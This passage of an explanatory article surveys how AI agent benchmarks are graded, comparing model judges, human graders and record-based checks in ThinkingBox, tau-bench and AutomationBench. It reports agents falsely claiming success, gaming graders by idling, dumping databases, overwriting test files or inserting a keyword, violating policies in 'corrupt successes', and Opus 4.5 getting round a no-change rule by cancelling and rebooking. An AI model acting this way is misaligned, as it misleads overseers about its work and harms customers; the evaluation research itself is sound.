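Precision doesn't count good runs that the grader failed, and the fixed rules failed many of them. On the WebArena tasks, experts passed 55.1% of the Claude agent's runs, while the rules passed 30.8%, so the rules rejected at least 44% of the runs that experts considered good. The rules also reversed the order of the GPT-4o and Qwen agents. Experts passed 42.3% of the GPT-4o agent's runs and 33.3% of the Qwen agent's, but the rules put the GPT-4o agent four points behind. Each pairing of agent and benchmark has only about 70 runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the 24-point gap on the Claude agent's runs is too large to be chance.

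This supports a common argument for model judges, that they can accept a solution nobody wrote a rule for. WebJudge with GPT-4o gave the Claude agent 52.6% on the same tasks, close to the experts' figure, but with o4-mini it gave 33.3%, almost as low as the rules' figure. The o4-mini version had the best precision of any judge, partly because it passed so few runs. Its scores, averaged over the agents and three of the benchmarks, were further from the experts' scores than the rules' scores were.

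### Microsoft's attempt at a better judge

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a more elaborate judge from Microsoft Research, the Universal Verifier. It first writes a rubric from the task alone. Then it rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the top few per criterion, so that evidence for one doesn't crowd out evidence for another. It scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and text and then with the screenshots, because a difference between the two scores can expose an invented claim. A separate pass looks for unwanted side effects. In one run, for example, the agent put a car part in the cart when the user had only asked for a comparison of shipping options.

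The verifier gives a process score, which measures how well the agent worked, and an outcome verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because the site requires a login can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

About half of the improvement during development came from better rubrics. Early rubrics often included requirements the user had never mentioned. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by the performers on Spotify. Its rubric also required ticket prices and web links, so a good run failed with 5 points out of 9. Without the invented criteria, it passed with 5 out of 6. Other rubrics deducted points twice for one mistake, for example for naming the wrong neighbourhood and again for searching for hotels there. Rosset and colleagues also stopped writing and scoring the rubric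 in a single model call, because the model tended to write criteria that fitted what the agent had done.

The comparison of judges used 140 runs graded by Microsoft's experts and 106 graded by outside annotators. All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent.

| Judge and its model | False-pass rate, Microsoft's runs | Good runs failed | False-pass rate, outside runs | Good runs failed |
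|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Giving the older judges a newer model made them much stricter, but also made them fail more good runs. The Universal Verifier had the lowest false-pass rate on both sets, though it failed almost a third of good runs.

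These results may overstate the verifier's accuracy. The developers tuned it on Microsoft's 140 runs, so the 1% is probably optimistic. The outside annotators gave their final grades after reading the verifier's verdict and reasoning. Measured against their earlier grades, the verifier had a similar false-pass rate, 5%, but it failed 62% of good runs. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. They measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The verifier's kappa with the annotators was 0.58 using the final grades, similar to the kappa between annotators. Using the earlier grades, it was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators.

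The verifier can also pass a run that bought nothing. One task asked the agent to find a face wash and buy it on Amazon. The rubric required the agent to reach the last step before payment, because the user hadn't explicitly given permission to pay. This rule is sensible for testing on a real shop.

Rosset and colleagues then used the verifier to regrade existing benchmark runs. The same WebVoyager runs by an agent built on GPT-5 scored 90.6% with the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% with the verifier. Fara-7B fell from 74.6% to 37.9%, so the gap between the two agents was about 16 points with the original judge and 33 with the verifier.

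GPT-5's true score is probably between 71% and 91%. The verifier's figure is 71.0%, but it fails many good runs. With the verifier's error rates on the outside runs, the correction formula gives an impossible true success rate of 103%, evidently because error rates measured on a weak agent don't carry over to a strong one.

### What human graders miss

Human grades are the reference for all these comparisons, but people also make mistakes. In Microsoft's outside set, the two annotators initially disagreed about the outcome of 22 of the 106 tasks. AgentRewardBench's experts agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. One of Microsoft's experts reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had passed and thought 8 had failed.

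Some disagreement between graders comes from vague tasks. If the task is to "search for the latest preprints about quantum computing", one grader may pass the run once the search has started, while another expects to see a paper in the answer. Akkil and colleagues wrote success criteria for every task, including acceptable variations, and their annotators agreed 95.9% of the time. Clear criteria help graders agree, but two graders can still both be wrong if they see the same incomplete screenshot.

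People also give credit for work that looks careful. After reading the verifier's reasoning, Microsoft's outside annotators changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had passed a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met a list of conditions because the agent had set all the filters correctly, but the results showed a cheaper car. The same annotator had accepted a plausible list of services at a UPS shop, though none of the screenshots showed those services. Anyone could check these mistakes, but in other cases the annotators may have deferred to the verifier's confident reasoning. Giving them some deliberately wrong verdicts would show how often that happens.

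Some facts aren't in the screenshots. A page can look finished when the agent hasn't saved its changes, or when an operation has failed without a warning. What a grader can see also depends on the agent. In the Online-Mind2Web tests, SeeAct and Agent-E captured pages beyond the visible part of the screen, while Browser Use, Operator and the Claude agents captured only the visible part. If two agents both ordered dinner for the wrong day, a delivery date below the edge of the screen could therefore appear in one agent's screenshots but not the other's.

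### Where judges stand in late 2026

Despite these errors, most developers will keep using model judges, mainly because human grading is expensive. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* offers human grading of all 300 Online-Mind2Web runs for $3,500, and $10 for each additional run. This is affordable for a published score, but grading 100,000 runs would cost about $1 million. The Universal Verifier made 65 model calls to grade a typical run with 47 screenshots, while the cheapest version of WebJudge makes two calls to a large model and also uses a small one.

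The choice of judge still makes published scores hard to compare. Steel, which keeps a leaderboard of Online-Mind2Web results, warns that people, WebJudge and developers' own judges can give the same agent different scores. Rosset and colleagues, for example, got 62.0% for GPT-5 using the benchmark's judge and 48.6% using their own. On Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, GPT-5 scores 42.3% and 32.0% with two other agent programs.

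Several judges can vote on a run. In Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues' *WebSP-Eval* (2026), a panel of three models grades changes to privacy and security settings on live websites, most of them in user accounts. Voting reduces random mistakes, but it can't supply a fact that is missing from every screenshot.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent judge that writes a rubric, checks whichever requirements are still open and decides what evidence to inspect next. It treats the agent's own statements only as leads. When given only a recording of the run, it is better than earlier judges but far from reliable. It agreed with human labels on 87.2% of runs in a general collection and 70.4% in the hardest part of that collection, where an ordinary single-call judge agreed on 57.4%. Replacing the underlying model with a stronger one raised VeriCUA's result on the hard runs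 to 73.1% but hardly changed the results of two competing judges.

VeriCUA can also inspect the phone or computer that the agent used, including its files and databases. Sun and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks that include programs for checking the result, and used those programs' verdicts as the reference.

| Benchmark | False-pass rate, ordinary judge | False-pass rate, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
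|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

Part of the improvement comes from VeriCUA declining to decide some runs, which the table counts as failed. It still failed or left undecided 40% of the successful ScienceBoard runs, the same share that the ordinary judge failed. Across the three benchmarks, it rejected about 80% of agents' false reports of completion. On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a version that could see only the screen. Access to files and app data let the full version decide more runs without adding false passes, and every extra correct decision depended on something it had read there.

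## How does grading by the records an agent leaves behind work?

VeriCUA had to look for evidence on phones and computers that other people had designed. The builders of an imitation service can read all of its records, so a short program can decide whether most runs succeeded without using a model as a judge. The builders also choose what the records contain before the agent starts, which is just as important because a change can be attributed to the agent only if the starting state is known.

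### The steps of one run

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system for building and running such tests. Each task has starting records, a customer's goal, tools for the agent, instructions for a simulated customer and a list of checks that the agent never sees. A run has six steps.

1. The system starts a fresh copy of the imitation service and loads the starting records. Nothing carries over from earlier runs, even when several runs of the same task happen at once.
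2. The agent receives the company's policy, descriptions of its tools and the customer's opening message.
3. The agent looks things up, asks questions and makes changes, while a second language model plays the customer. The customer knows facts that the opening message leaves out, such as a booking reference, and gives them only when the agent asks.
4. When the agent signals that it has finished, the system reads the final records through a channel that the agent can't use.
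5. A program compares the final records with the expected ones.
6. The system shuts down the copy, even if the run crashed.

Li and colleagues write the verdict as a product. Each check c is 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, and with m checks the verdict V is

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ.

A single 0 makes the whole product 0, so an agent that meets nine conditions out of ten fails.

The checks don't depend on the order of the agent's steps, so it can read a support ticket first, or repeat a lookup after a network error, and still pass.

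### A hotel booking, check by check

The main example in Microsoft's post about ThinkingBox is a guest who wants a quiet room. The guest already has a booking and an open support ticket about the request. The table shows what the records must look like after the agent finishes, along with an invented near miss. In the near miss, the agent never looks for existing tickets, so it opens a new one, describes its work there and marks it solved.

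| What the grader looks at | At the start | Required at the end | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special requests on the booking | None | Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines | Correct |
| Existing support ticket | Open | Solved, with the resolution "modification-completed" | Still open |
| Dates, room type and price | As booked | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| All other bookings and tickets | As loaded | Unchanged, with none added | One extra ticket |
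| Closing message | None yet | Explains that the room is subject to availability | Correct |

The verdict on the near miss is 1 × 0 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. The guest would have no complaint, since the request is on the booking, but the hotel's staff now have an open ticket for work that is already done. Li and colleagues put old tickets in the starting records partly to catch agents that always open a new one.

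ThinkingBox calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the database's contents, and compares it with the hash of the expected database rather than checking the records row by row. Any difference in the data changes the hash, so the comparison also catches unwanted changes that nobody thought to list. If the hashes differ, the program reports which fields are wrong. Agents describe their work on tickets in their own words and still pass, so the comparison presumably ignores some free text. The closing message can also take many forms, so a model judge answers one narrow yes-or-no question about it.

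Li and colleagues show a run of this task that GPT-5.4 passed. The agent searched the hotel's policy, asked for the booking reference and email address, and looked up the booking, the guest's profile and any open tickets. It then added the request and solved the existing ticket. Its note on the booking read only "quiet room", with no mention of elevators, so the test for that run was evidently less strict than the one in Microsoft's post.

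### From τ-bench to AutomationBench

ThinkingBox builds on the benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which gave agents a database of shop orders or flight reservations, a policy to follow and a customer played by GPT-4. An agent passed a task only if the final database was identical to the expected one and the agent's messages contained any facts the customer needed.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, the customer wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save. The run passes only if the agent records the return of the bottle, changes nothing else and mentions both 54.04 and 41.64.

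This method needs tasks with exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the customers' instructions until they could find no ambiguity. They ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks it rarely or never passed.

The best agent in 2024, built on GPT-4o, passed 61.2% of runs in the retail tasks and 35.2% in the airline tasks. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google now lists a score of 82.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a cleaned-up subset of the airline tasks.

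A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added the telecom tasks, in which the simulated customer can also act, so the final state depends on how well the agent explains things as well as on what it does itself. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.3% on the telecom tasks, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page, so they no longer separate the best models. The airline tasks still leave some room for improvement, with a top score of 79.9% for Claude Fable 5 at the end of October 2026, according to OpenRouter's *tau2 bench airline* page.

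Li and colleagues note that the tests in AppWorld, the 2024 benchmark behind Advani's figures on simulated apps, accept alternative solutions and still detect unwanted changes. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay back a friend, such a test could accept a payment from either of the user's cards but fail a run that also deleted a message. τ-bench also rejects unwanted changes, because the two databases must match exactly, but for the same reason it would accept a payment from only one of the cards.

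Zapier, a company that connects business software, released *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) in April 2026. It spreads the work across 47 simulated applications, including email, calendars, spreadsheets and customer databases. According to the paper, AppWorld tasks also cross between apps but don't include company rules, while τ-bench and its successors have the rules but keep each task inside one application. AutomationBench agents must also use keyword search to find the right functions among about 500, and they have no customer to ask.

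In one of the printed examples, a Zoom meeting and a calendar event clash at 2 pm. The event has priority under a policy in a spreadsheet because the chief technology officer is attending, so the agent must add the word "RESCHEDULED" to the Zoom meeting's title and post a summary in one Slack channel. The agent also finds an email from an outside partner asking for the opposite, but under the policy, it must ignore that request. Six of the checks test that the agent did not rename the calendar event, change any of four similar meetings or events, or post in the other channel.

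Shepard and Salimans added prohibitions because an agent could otherwise meet the requirements by doing too much, such as emailing the whole company to make sure the right person gets the message. A list of prohibitions catches only the unwanted changes that its author foresaw. Comparing the whole database catches the others, but requires the author to specify one exact final state.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) divides the benchmark's checks into objectives, which the agent has to achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. In July 2026, every model the company tested broke some guardrails, from 0.46 per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. On Artificial Analysis' current *AutomationBench-AA* page, small older models such as Gemma 3 12B have the fewest violations, at 0.00 per task, probably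 because they did very little and so had few chances to break anything. Side effects are therefore worth measuring only together with how much of the work the agent completed.

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 9.9%. Opus declared success in 72% of its failed runs, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. Even small models passed 80% to 100% of the tasks when given a sheet of hints about which functions to use, so the low scores did not come from impossible tasks.

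Scores have risen quickly since then, but they depend heavily on the scoring rule. Gemini 4 Neon now completes 94% of the objectives, but its main score from Artificial Analysis is 79.3%, because that score counts objectives only where the agent broke no guardrail. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives no partial credit, and its top score is 56.32%. The nearly 12,000 checks average about 18 per task, and an agent with a 97% chance of meeting each of 18 independent checks would pass only 58% of tasks.

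### ThinkingBox: 507 tasks, 20 runs each

The ThinkingBox benchmark has 507 tasks at five fictional companies: an online shop (98 tasks), a hotel-booking company (104), a car insurer (100), the internal help desk of a digital bank (104) and the IT and HR desk of a consulting firm (101). Li and colleagues based them on confidential support cases but invented all the people and records. The policies range in length from 945 words for the shop to 3,684 for the hotel-booking company.

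For 477 of the tasks, the verdict depends only on the records. The other 30 also include a question about the agent's closing message, such as whether it kept a hotel's confidential classification private. The agent can take any route, but each task has one correct ending, as in τ-bench. Li and colleagues left out cases with several defensible endings.

GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer, who is always cooperative and never changes the goal. The simulated customer can still make an agent fail unfairly, for example by inventing an order number. Li and colleagues had two model judges check 19,390 of the customer's replies for such errors. The judges flagged 6.3% for a contradiction or an unsupported claim that could affect the task. Human reviewers agreed with about half of the flags they checked, so the true rate may be closer to 3%. The rate seems to depend on the agent, since the judges flagged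 24% of replies to GPT-5.2 and 0.4% of replies to Qwen3.6-27B.

The main results cover 14 models that Microsoft had not trained on ThinkingBox's verdicts. Each model attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. Claude Opus 5's runs cost an estimated $3,206 in model fees, which is less than twenty runs of the dinner task alone would cost with real meals.

Single-run scores ranged from 4.66% for Mistral-Large-3 to 66.50% for Claude Opus 5. The models averaged 58.8% on the shop tasks, which were the easiest, and 33.2% on the insurance tasks, which were the hardest. Li and colleagues suggest that models may know standard shop procedures better. Despite its top overall score, Claude Opus 5 passed only 50.0% of the hotel runs, compared with 68.1% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 99.3% in the τ²-bench telecom tasks, passed 8.3% of the insurance runs. A high score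 on one imitation service is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another, even when the grading method is nearly the same.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

The simple formulas for pass@k and pass^k start from a known chance of success, p. Researchers don't know p and have to estimate both figures from saved runs. Suppose they ran a task n times and c of the runs succeeded. If they now pick k of the saved runs at random, the chance that all k are successes is

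pass^k = c/n × (c − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1).

The chance that at least one is a success is 1 minus the chance that all k are failures. With d = n − c failures, that is

pass@k = 1 − d/n × (d − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (d − k + 1)/(n − k + 1).

Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, write the same estimates with binomial coefficients, with pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. If an agent passes 15 of 20 runs of a task, pass^3 is 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18, or 40%, and pass@3 is 1 − 5/20 × 4/19 × 3/18, or 99%.

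These estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, but they become very coarse when k equals n. With 20 runs, a task counts towards pass^20 only if all 20 succeeded, so an agent that passed 19 gets the same zero as one that passed none.

Li and colleagues instead use (c/n)^k, which gives the agent with 19 passes a score of 0.95^20, or 36%. This separates models better on hard tasks, but it makes them look more reliable than they are. If an agent's true chance of passing a task is 95%, its chance of passing 20 times in a row is 36%, but this formula gives 52% on average.

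The published figures seem to mix the two methods. Claude Opus 5's pass^20 of 47.53% is the share of tasks it passed every time, 241 out of 507. Qwen3.8-27B's 10.93% is the more generous estimate, since the model passed all 20 runs on only 38 tasks, or 7.5%. The counts in the last three columns below are safer for comparing models.

| Model | Single runs passed | pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Tasks always passed | Tasks never passed | Tasks sometimes passed |
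|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 | 67 | 358 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 25.36% | 102 | 58 | 347 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 | 408 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 | 54 | 415 |

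### Why success must be concentrated in some tasks

Claude Opus 5's chance of success must vary greatly from task to task. If it had the same 66.5% chance of passing every task, and each run was independent, the chance of 20 passes in a row on a given task would be 0.665^20, or about one in 3,500. You wouldn't expect that even once in 507 tasks, but it happened on 241. The model also failed 106 tasks 20 times in a row, and the chance of that on any one task would be about three in ten billion.

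An average hides this variation. If an agent always passes half of its tasks and never passes the other half, its single-run score, pass@20 and pass^20 are all 50%. If another agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, its single-run score is also 50%, but its pass@20 is almost 100% and its pass^20 is about one in a million. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are closer to the first agent, and Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi-K3 are closer to the second.

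Claude Opus 5's results were concentrated in tasks it either always passed or never passed. About 71% of its successful runs came from the 241 tasks it always passed, and about 62% of its failed runs came from the 106 it never passed. Qwen3.8-27B had mixed results on 415 tasks and passed 54% of its runs on them.

τ-bench showed the same pattern in 2024. GPT-4o passed 61.2% of single runs on the retail tasks, and its pass^8, the chance of passing a task in all eight of eight runs, was just under 25%. If GPT-4o had been equally likely to pass every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

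Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but ThinkingBox resets the records after each attempt, which a hotel can't do with real bookings. For those, an operator would probably do better with Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, if tests can show in advance which requests they handle reliably. Such tests are also easier with a model that fails the same tasks every time.

At least 75 of the 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 never passed have a solution that the grader accepts, because Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once. Passing a task 20 times out of 20 doesn't prove that an agent will always succeed. An agent with an 86% chance of passing would still pass 20 times in a row about one time in twenty.

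### What the failed runs look like

To test how many failures a cruder grader would miss, Li and colleagues checked 79,853 failed runs by 12 models for three simple signs of completion.

| Sign of completion | Share of failed runs that show it |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with a finished message and no open question | 84.9% |
| It had also used at least one tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool reply also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

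A grader that relied on all three signs together would therefore have a false-pass rate of 67%. A good model judge reading the whole transcript might do better, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

Comparing the records shows what went wrong. In 78% of the failed runs, at least one field had the wrong value. An expected record or change was missing in 25%, and there was an extra, unwanted one in 43%. These groups overlap because one mistake can cause several differences. The near miss with the hotel tickets, for example, would count as both a wrong value and an extra record. A grader that looked only for the required changes would overlook the extra, unwanted ones.

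Li and colleagues also gave each failed run one of four labels, based on what happened in the transcript.

| Label | Average share of failures | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | 79.9% | An error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup from which the agent didn't recover |
| Wrong state update | 10.3% | A change that went through but was wrong |
| Incomplete user resolution | 7.0% | An unfinished, contradictory or premature answer to the customer |
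| No state-changing action | 2.9% | Lookups, but no attempt at the required change |

In a typical tool-usage failure, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal system asked for permission to make changes. The agent tried to grant it and got an error because the employee already had some access. The agent should have revoked the old access, granted the new access and recorded the change in a ticket. It did none of this but told the employee that it had updated the access.

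Other failures produce no error message. In one, an insurance customer asked for more time to pay a bill. The agent looked up the customer's history, which showed two earlier payment arrangements. That was the maximum for that customer, but the agent granted a third. Every tool worked, and the closing message accurately described what the agent had done.

Li and colleagues point out that the labels describe failures but don't show what caused them. A program checks the labels in a fixed order and assigns the first that fits. Tool usage comes first, so a run with an unresolved error gets the tool usage label even if the agent also misread the policy. The bank case could equally count as a missing change.

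A label can describe something that the grader never checked. In one of the shop tasks, the agent marked a ticket as solved when it should have put it on hold, and then ended with the fragment "In the meantime?". The run was labeled "incomplete user resolution", but it failed because of the ticket, since the grader doesn't check the closing message in any shop task. About 12% of failures in the shop tasks carry this label.

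The large share for tool usage, which reaches 96.4% for Claude Opus 5, needs the same caution. Li and colleagues labelled only failed runs, so nobody knows how often successful runs show the same signs. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.7 tool errors per run across successful and failed runs. To find out how many failures the errors caused, researchers could restart failed runs from just before an error, supply the correct tool call and see how many then pass.

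## What can a correct final record still hide?

A pass on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from 2024, may not prove that the agent did its job. The benchmark compares the final database records with the expected ones, and these can also match because the agent did nothing, because it broke a rule that leaves no trace in the records, or because the conversation ended before it could make a mistake. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises this comparison as "rigorous" and "deterministic", and it is deterministic in that the same final records always get the same verdict.

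### Passing by doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested τ-bench with an agent that returned an empty response to every request. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where the GPT-4o agent passed 35%.

The idle agent passed tasks in which the right answer is a refusal. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. A good agent looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable and says no. This leaves the database unchanged, as it would be if the agent never replied. The idle agent gets the same result every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every k, while a real agent's pass^k usually falls as k grows. The idle agent's lead over the GPT-4o agent would therefore grow with k, although pass^k is meant to reward reliability.

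The grader also searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needs, so an agent can pass this check by sending the customer the entire database. This trick raised scores to 40% in the airline tasks and 9.6% in the retail tasks.

Zhu and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that seven had flaws that could cause a run to be graded incorrectly. In the programming benchmark SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. Flaws can also lower scores, as in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that relied on details of live websites. When those details changed, 13 of its 46 tasks in the Chrome browser broke, which lowered one agent's score on them by 28 percentage points.

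The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers whether only an agent with the relevant ability can solve each task, whether a pass means the agent solved it, and whether the developers report known weaknesses. It has three requirements for checks of final records.

- The reference answer must cover every final state that a successful agent could reach.
- The grader must look at records that should stay the same as well as those that should change.
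- The expected result must be complex enough that an agent can't reach it by a trivial or random change.

Zhu and colleagues judged that τ-bench met the first two requirements and failed the third. OSWorld and WebArena failed the second because they checked only the records relevant to the task. Under the checklist, developers should also publish the scores of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Only one of the ten benchmarks had done anything similar.

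Developers have since fixed some of the flaws. Zhu and colleagues corrected CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark whose grader had searched a database log for the command SLEEP without checking that the command had run. Agents could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) note in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that τ²-bench fixes several known problems with τ-bench's task descriptions and scoring.

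A better database comparison can't fix the grading of refusal tasks, however, because an agent that correctly refuses leaves the same record as one that does nothing. The grader needs other evidence, such as a lookup of the ticket or a correct explanation to the customer. Developers can also report refusal tasks separately, much as Artificial Analysis separates guardrails from objectives.

### The right booking at the wrong price

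In one τ-bench run, a customer flying from Newark to Chicago asked for an upgrade from basic economy to economy. The agent, built on Mistral-Large-3, guessed the new fare and quoted a difference of $69. The customer agreed to pay that from a gift card, but the agent then made a change that cost $209. The cabin, passenger, bags and payment method matched the expected records, so the run passed.

The case comes from *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026). The researchers work for Amadeus, a travel technology company. They looked for successful runs in which the agent had broken a rule or misinformed the customer, and found several kinds.

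- An agent built on Kimi-K2-Thinking made the right flight change but told the customer that the second flight left at 5 pm. It left at 11 pm.
- The same model twice tried to use the travel certificate that the customer had chosen, got an error and switched to a gift card without asking. The reference answers happened to require the gift card.
- GPT-5 looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member and found a regular membership. It then handed the case to human staff with a note that described the customer as Gold.
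- Mistral's agent quoted $474 extra to move three passengers to business class, because it had used the fare for one passenger as the fare for all three. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the change. The reference answer was to change nothing, so the run passed.

To measure how common this was, Cao and colleagues ran three models on the airline and retail tasks, four times per task. GPT-5 then judged the runs by reading the company's policy, the reference information for the task and the full transcript, and answering a set of yes-or-no questions. The answers to six of these questions determined whether a success counted as clean.

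| Category | What the judge asks |
|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Did the agent's actions follow the company's rules? |
| Policy faithfulness | Did the agent describe those rules correctly? |
| Execution consistency | Did the agent's claims about its actions match what it did? |
| Data faithfulness | Did the agent report prices, dates and other data correctly? |
| Intent adherence | Did the agent respect the customer's stated wishes? |
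| Question fulfilment | Did the agent answer every direct question or explain why not? |

Each answer I is 1 for yes or 0 for no. The researchers multiply them by U, the benchmark's own verdict, to get a stricter verdict U′:

U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆.

They call a run a "corrupt success" if U is 1 but U′ is 0. The share of successes that are corrupt can be calculated from the two success rates.

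| Model and domain | Runs passed | Passed without violations | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58%, 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44%, 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31%, 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28%, 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46%, 3% |
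| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18%, 2% |

The stricter rule also puts Kimi's model 11 points ahead of Mistral's in the retail tasks, whereas Mistral's led by seven under the original rule. In the airline tasks, the most common violation varied by model. For GPT-5 it was an action that the policy forbade, for Kimi's model it was a misstatement of the policy, and for Mistral's it was wrong data, such as a made-up flight or a miscalculated refund.

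False alarms by the judge explain little of this. The researchers checked 150 of its findings by hand and agreed with 134. They also reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged, and confirmed about 95% as corrupt. But they report no similar review of the successes it passed as clean, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. This matters most for GPT-5, whose 27% may be too low because it judged its own runs and may have favoured them, as models did in the WebVoyager tests.

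The percentages also mix serious and minor violations. Charging a customer $209 after they agreed to $69 counts the same as making a categorical statement about cancellations without referring to the policy. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. Until someone does, the 27% to 78% figure is best read as the share of successes with at least one violation, which is larger than the share that would have harmed anyone.

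### When the reference answer is wrong

Some of the violations may come from faults in the benchmark. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench.

In nine tasks, the reference answer contradicts the policy the agent has to follow, for example by cancelling a booking that doesn't qualify for cancellation. Eight have ambiguous instructions. The other eight have database or grading errors, such as a date of birth that differs between the reference answer and the customer's record, or an upgrade tool that changes the price but not the cabin. Zhu and colleagues had missed these problems with their checklist. They gave τ-bench full marks for verified reference answers and solvable tasks, citing the benchmark's own paper.

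If a task's reference answer breaks the policy, an agent can pass only by breaking it too. In one of Cao and colleagues' corrupt successes, Mistral's agent changed a passenger's destination from one New York airport to another, which the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues list a task whose reference answer requires a forbidden change of destination. If the two tasks are the same, Mistral's agent had to break the rule to pass.

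The faulty tasks lowered scores considerably. Across 13 models, Kirgis and colleagues found an average pass^5 of 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies an average of 1.6% on the faulty ones. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed. But Amazon researchers separately found 24 faulty tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues had also identified before learning of the Amazon audit. Most of the faults are therefore probably real, though the exact number depends on the reviewer.

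Models were less selective than either group of people. Given the same transcripts and a detailed rubric, GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. Both flagged nearly all of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues had rejected, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 others and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine. A developer who removed every task that a model flagged would lose many that people considered sound.

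A reference answer can also be correct but incomplete. In another of Cao and colleagues' runs, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel it, change it or add insurance. It then offered the customer a new flight for $186, which the airline's policy allowed. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation before GPT-5 could book it.

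The run passed only because of that interruption. The task's written requirements said the agent must not cancel or change the original ticket, and a new booking would have done neither. But the database comparison allowed no changes at all, so the run would have failed if the customer had got the flight.

### The loophole that Opus 4.5 found

It is harder to say whether the τ²-bench airline case described by Anthropic was a false fail. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the description from the company's system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. The airline's policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, and the grader expected the agent to refuse them. Opus 4.5 found two ways around the rule.

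- It cancelled the booking and made a new one, on the grounds that neither step is a modification.
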